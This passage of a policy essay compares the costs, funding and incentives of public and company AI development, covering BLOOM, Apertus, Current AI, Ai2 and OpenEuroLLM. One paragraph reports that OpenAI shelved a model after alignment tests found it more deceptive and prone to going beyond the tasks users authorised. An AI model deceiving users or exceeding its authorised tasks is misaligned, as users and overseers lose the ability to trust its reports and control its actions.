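BLOOM, the BigScience workshop's model, was outdated soon after its release in 2022. BigScience trained the 176-billion-parameter model on only about 366 billion tokens, or two per parameter. The month training began, DeepMind published research suggesting that about 20 tokens per parameter made better use of the same computing. Within a year, Meta had released much smaller models trained on far more text.

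BLOOM's size also made it expensive to run. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 352 gigabytes, so they need at least five processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and operators typically used eight. At $2.50 per processor-hour, running one copy continuously on eight processors costs about $175,000 a year, however few people use it.

The workshop was planned to last about a year. In late 2022 it released BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM that follows instructions, but it didn't build a successor. Some participants went on to a new project on models for programming. People can still download BLOOM, and many researchers learned from it how to train a large model. Running it as a public service would have required funding for years after the launch.

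Serving many people costs far more than keeping one copy of a model available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people each get 5,000 tokens a day from a 70B model, and that one copy running on four processors produces 2,000 tokens a second. The average load would be about 58,000 tokens a second, which takes 29 copies. Busy hours would take three times as many, or 87. At 2.50 dollars per processor-hour, keeping all 87 on would cost about 7.6 million dollars a year. Three years would cost about as much as the computing for Apertus 1.5.

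Public AI, the non-profit that hosts Apertus for the public, meets such costs with help from partners, including Amazon Web Services, Intel, the cloud companies Exoscale and Cudo Compute, and public computing centres in Germany and Australia. Staff from Amazon and Intel helped build the system, which now also helps host EuroLLM and Spain's ALIA, and volunteers contribute code. Having several partners gives the service some protection if one leaves, but their support depends on goodwill, and a hospital would want a firmer guarantee before relying on the service.

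A public service also has to compete with falling prices. According to Nolan, contractual discounts and price cuts that came with new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is more than 20 times the estimated value of the computing used for Apertus 1.5.

Updating a model takes less computing than training a new one. The logged continued pretraining for Apertus 1.5 used about 1.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity, compared with roughly 5 for pretraining version 1.0. But updates still take staff time. Users reported that Apertus 1.0 broke down in long conversations, especially when users switched languages, so the team added an automatic test for this problem. Each release candidate now goes through about 65 compatibility checks.

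People who download Apertus 1.5 from its official page have to accept a usage policy, which gives the team a way to notify them of updates. This partly makes up for the team's inability to patch other people's copies, but the notices won't reach people who get the model elsewhere.

Staff are probably the hardest resource for public bodies to keep. Apertus 1.5 lists a core team of 23, mostly from the two federal universities. Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays well for a government body, has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, enough to pay about 500 of those salaries for a year. Such offers are rare, but even ordinary company pay can attract researchers a public project has just trained. They may do good safety work in their new jobs, but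 the public project still has to replace them.

### New funding and its conditions

The largest new fund for public-interest AI is Current AI, a non-profit that launched at a summit in France in early 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reports commitments of more than 400 million dollars. France gave 100 million euros, and other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce. Current AI aims to raise 2.5 billion dollars over five years, and the reported commitments are about a sixth of that.

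The backers don't expect a financial return, which removes one source of pressure. But two are companies that sell AI and could lose customers to a successful free alternative. There is no public sign that they have influenced the project. Funders could reassure people by publishing the terms of each gift.

Current AI had only just started spending in July 2026, well over a year after its launch, but it then moved quickly. TIC's en la Web's *Current AI quiere ser la web pública de la IA* (2026) describes Alpha Chat, an open source chatbot that ten organisations built in seven weeks, and an offline device for 22 Indian languages. These products extend access to AI for people whom companies serve badly, but they do little directly for safety testing.

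In the United States, Ai2 was awarded 152 million dollars in 2025, with 75 million coming from the National Science Foundation and 77 million from Nvidia, including its own computers and software. Spread over the project's five years, that is about 30 million dollars a year, which is a good budget for research but tiny for a company developing frontier models. In June 2026, Britain also offered computing time to developers of open models. This kind of support covers experiments, but developers still have to find money for salaries and hosting.

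Ai2's recent work fits its budget. Its newest base models are small, but with so many published checkpoints they may be more useful to safety researchers than another mid-sized assistant. Ai2 has the means to lead in that kind of research for years, but it would soon fall behind companies if it competed with them on capability.

Europe spreads its money more widely. About 20 organisations share OpenEuroLLM's budget of 37.4 million euros over three years, 20.6 million of it from the EU. The project also gets time on public supercomputers. Even if the whole budget went to salaries of 100,000 euros a year, it would pay for about 125 people for three years, or about six per organisation.

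### Whether public bodies have better incentives

Delaying a model is expensive for a company that has promised to buy computers. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion within a year, slightly more than four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. According to EconoTimes, some of its agreements require payment even if it doesn't use the capacity. But Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September, so it could afford to hold back a model for a few months, even if its investors would dislike it.

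In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

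OpenAI's delay is strong evidence that companies don't always release what they have built, but weaker evidence that they will protect people who aren't their customers. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, and OpenAI was selling another new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in the meantime. A harder test would be a model that customers liked but that mainly endangered other people.

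The law gives some companies duties beyond profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other people affected by the company's conduct and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. The duty to balance these interests still leaves directors a lot of freedom, and outsiders will learn how they use it only when safety and revenue conflict.

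Companies that sell shares must also disclose serious risks to investors, and they can be sued for hiding them. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which would trigger extra safety rules. Universities that build models have no such duty to investors, so their disclosures depend more on grant terms and academic custom.

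Companies sometimes publish data too. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) uses Nvidia's Nemotron as his main example of a model between open-weight and fully open. Nvidia has a commercial reason to share data, because it sells processors and gains when more people can train models. Public projects also benefit. For example, the training data for Apertus 1.5 included an Nvidia dataset.

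Moonshot had a different reason to publish the weights of Kimi K3. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own computers and spread it further. The same reasoning doesn't apply to training data, because publishing it would help rivals and expose Moonshot to copyright claims. Firms like Nvidia, which profit when others train models, are the most likely to keep publishing data, but they can stop if their strategy changes.

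Public bodies have pressures of their own, including the desire for prestige. Public AI introduced the first Apertus as "the most powerful open-source language model ever released by a public institution". The abstract of the report on Apertus 1.5 lists the benchmarks on which the models lead but doesn't mention the safety tests. Researchers build careers on results that their peers admire, and a high score wins admiration more easily than a decision to cancel a release.

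National independence is another incentive to release models. Xu and colleagues open by presenting public models as an alternative to dependence on a few providers. A government that pays for independence gets none from a model that stays on a university's servers. Waiting therefore hurts a public body politically, much as it hurts a company financially, though it doesn't follow that ministers would overrule a safety team.

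Grants also push projects towards visible results before the money ends. OpenEuroLLM's three-year funding began in February 2025, and nearly two years in, the project released Prelude without safety training. The consortium may have thought early access more useful. But a project is likely to produce more releases if its funder counts those and not safety tests.

Public projects depend on companies for equipment. Nvidia makes the processors in Alps, pays about half of Ai2's largest public grant and publishes models that compete with both Apertus and Olmo. There is no evidence that it has interfered with either project. But a public laboratory that needed Nvidia's next processors would find it awkward to criticise the company's models. Governments should want at least some testers who don't depend on Nvidia for funding.

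The best-documented example of a developer holding back a model now comes from a company. The comparison is unfair to public bodies in one respect, because none of them has built a model dangerous enough to make that decision hard. It is plausible that public bodies have better incentives, but this remains largely untested.

### Who has the means and the motive

The balance differs from job to job:

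| Job | Public bodies and non-profits: means | Public bodies and non-profits: motive | Companies: means | Companies: motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, open data | Good. Researchers built the Common Pile, and Harvard's library released 983,004 books | Strong. Libraries and universities exist partly to share knowledge | Very good. Nvidia published much of Nemotron's data | Mixed. Nvidia sells processors to people who train models, but none of Mozilla's 16 open releases included the data recipe |
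| Testing tools | Good. Britain's institute built and maintains Inspect | Strong. It needs the tool for its own tests | Very good. Anthropic built Petri | Fairly strong for tools they use themselves, such as OpenAI's Evals and Meta's Llama Guard |
| Tests before release | Good only with access. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements | Strong for company models, mixed for their own. The Swiss team tested far beyond its legal duty, but Prelude came out without published safety results | Very good. OpenAI could test GPT-6.1 Astra long before outsiders could download or buy it | Mixed. OpenAI shelved that model, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to British testers |
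| Frontier safety research | Limited. Anthropic's training computing in 2025 cost 150 to 230 times the Apertus allocation | Strong. Canada and Germany pledged up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero | Very good. Anthropic could try safety training on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | Mixed. Anthropic has a legal public-benefit purpose and 70.7 billion dollars to pay within a year |
| A service people use | Limited. Public AI relies on partners' computers | Fairly strong. Current AI wants a free option for everyone | Very good. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost 9.86 billion dollars in one quarter | Very strong. Anthropic earned 17 billion dollars in the same quarter |

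More money would help public bodies most with data and tools, where they already have skilled teams and need steady funding for upkeep. For testing models before release, access matters more than money. CAISI and its British counterpart have capable staff, but a company could decline to show them a model even if their budgets doubled.

Frontier safety research is harder because access would solve only part of the problem. Testers who can query a company's model still can't retrain it with different data. Companies could run such experiments for them on agreed terms, or give them computing time and an unfinished version of a model. Either would cost a government much less than its own frontier laboratory, but the company would have to agree or be required to by law.

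A public body can offer an AI service without training its own model. It could host an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the best closed models and much more capable than Apertus. However, it would be unable to inspect the training data, and it would depend on companies continuing to publish their weights. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on technical ability.
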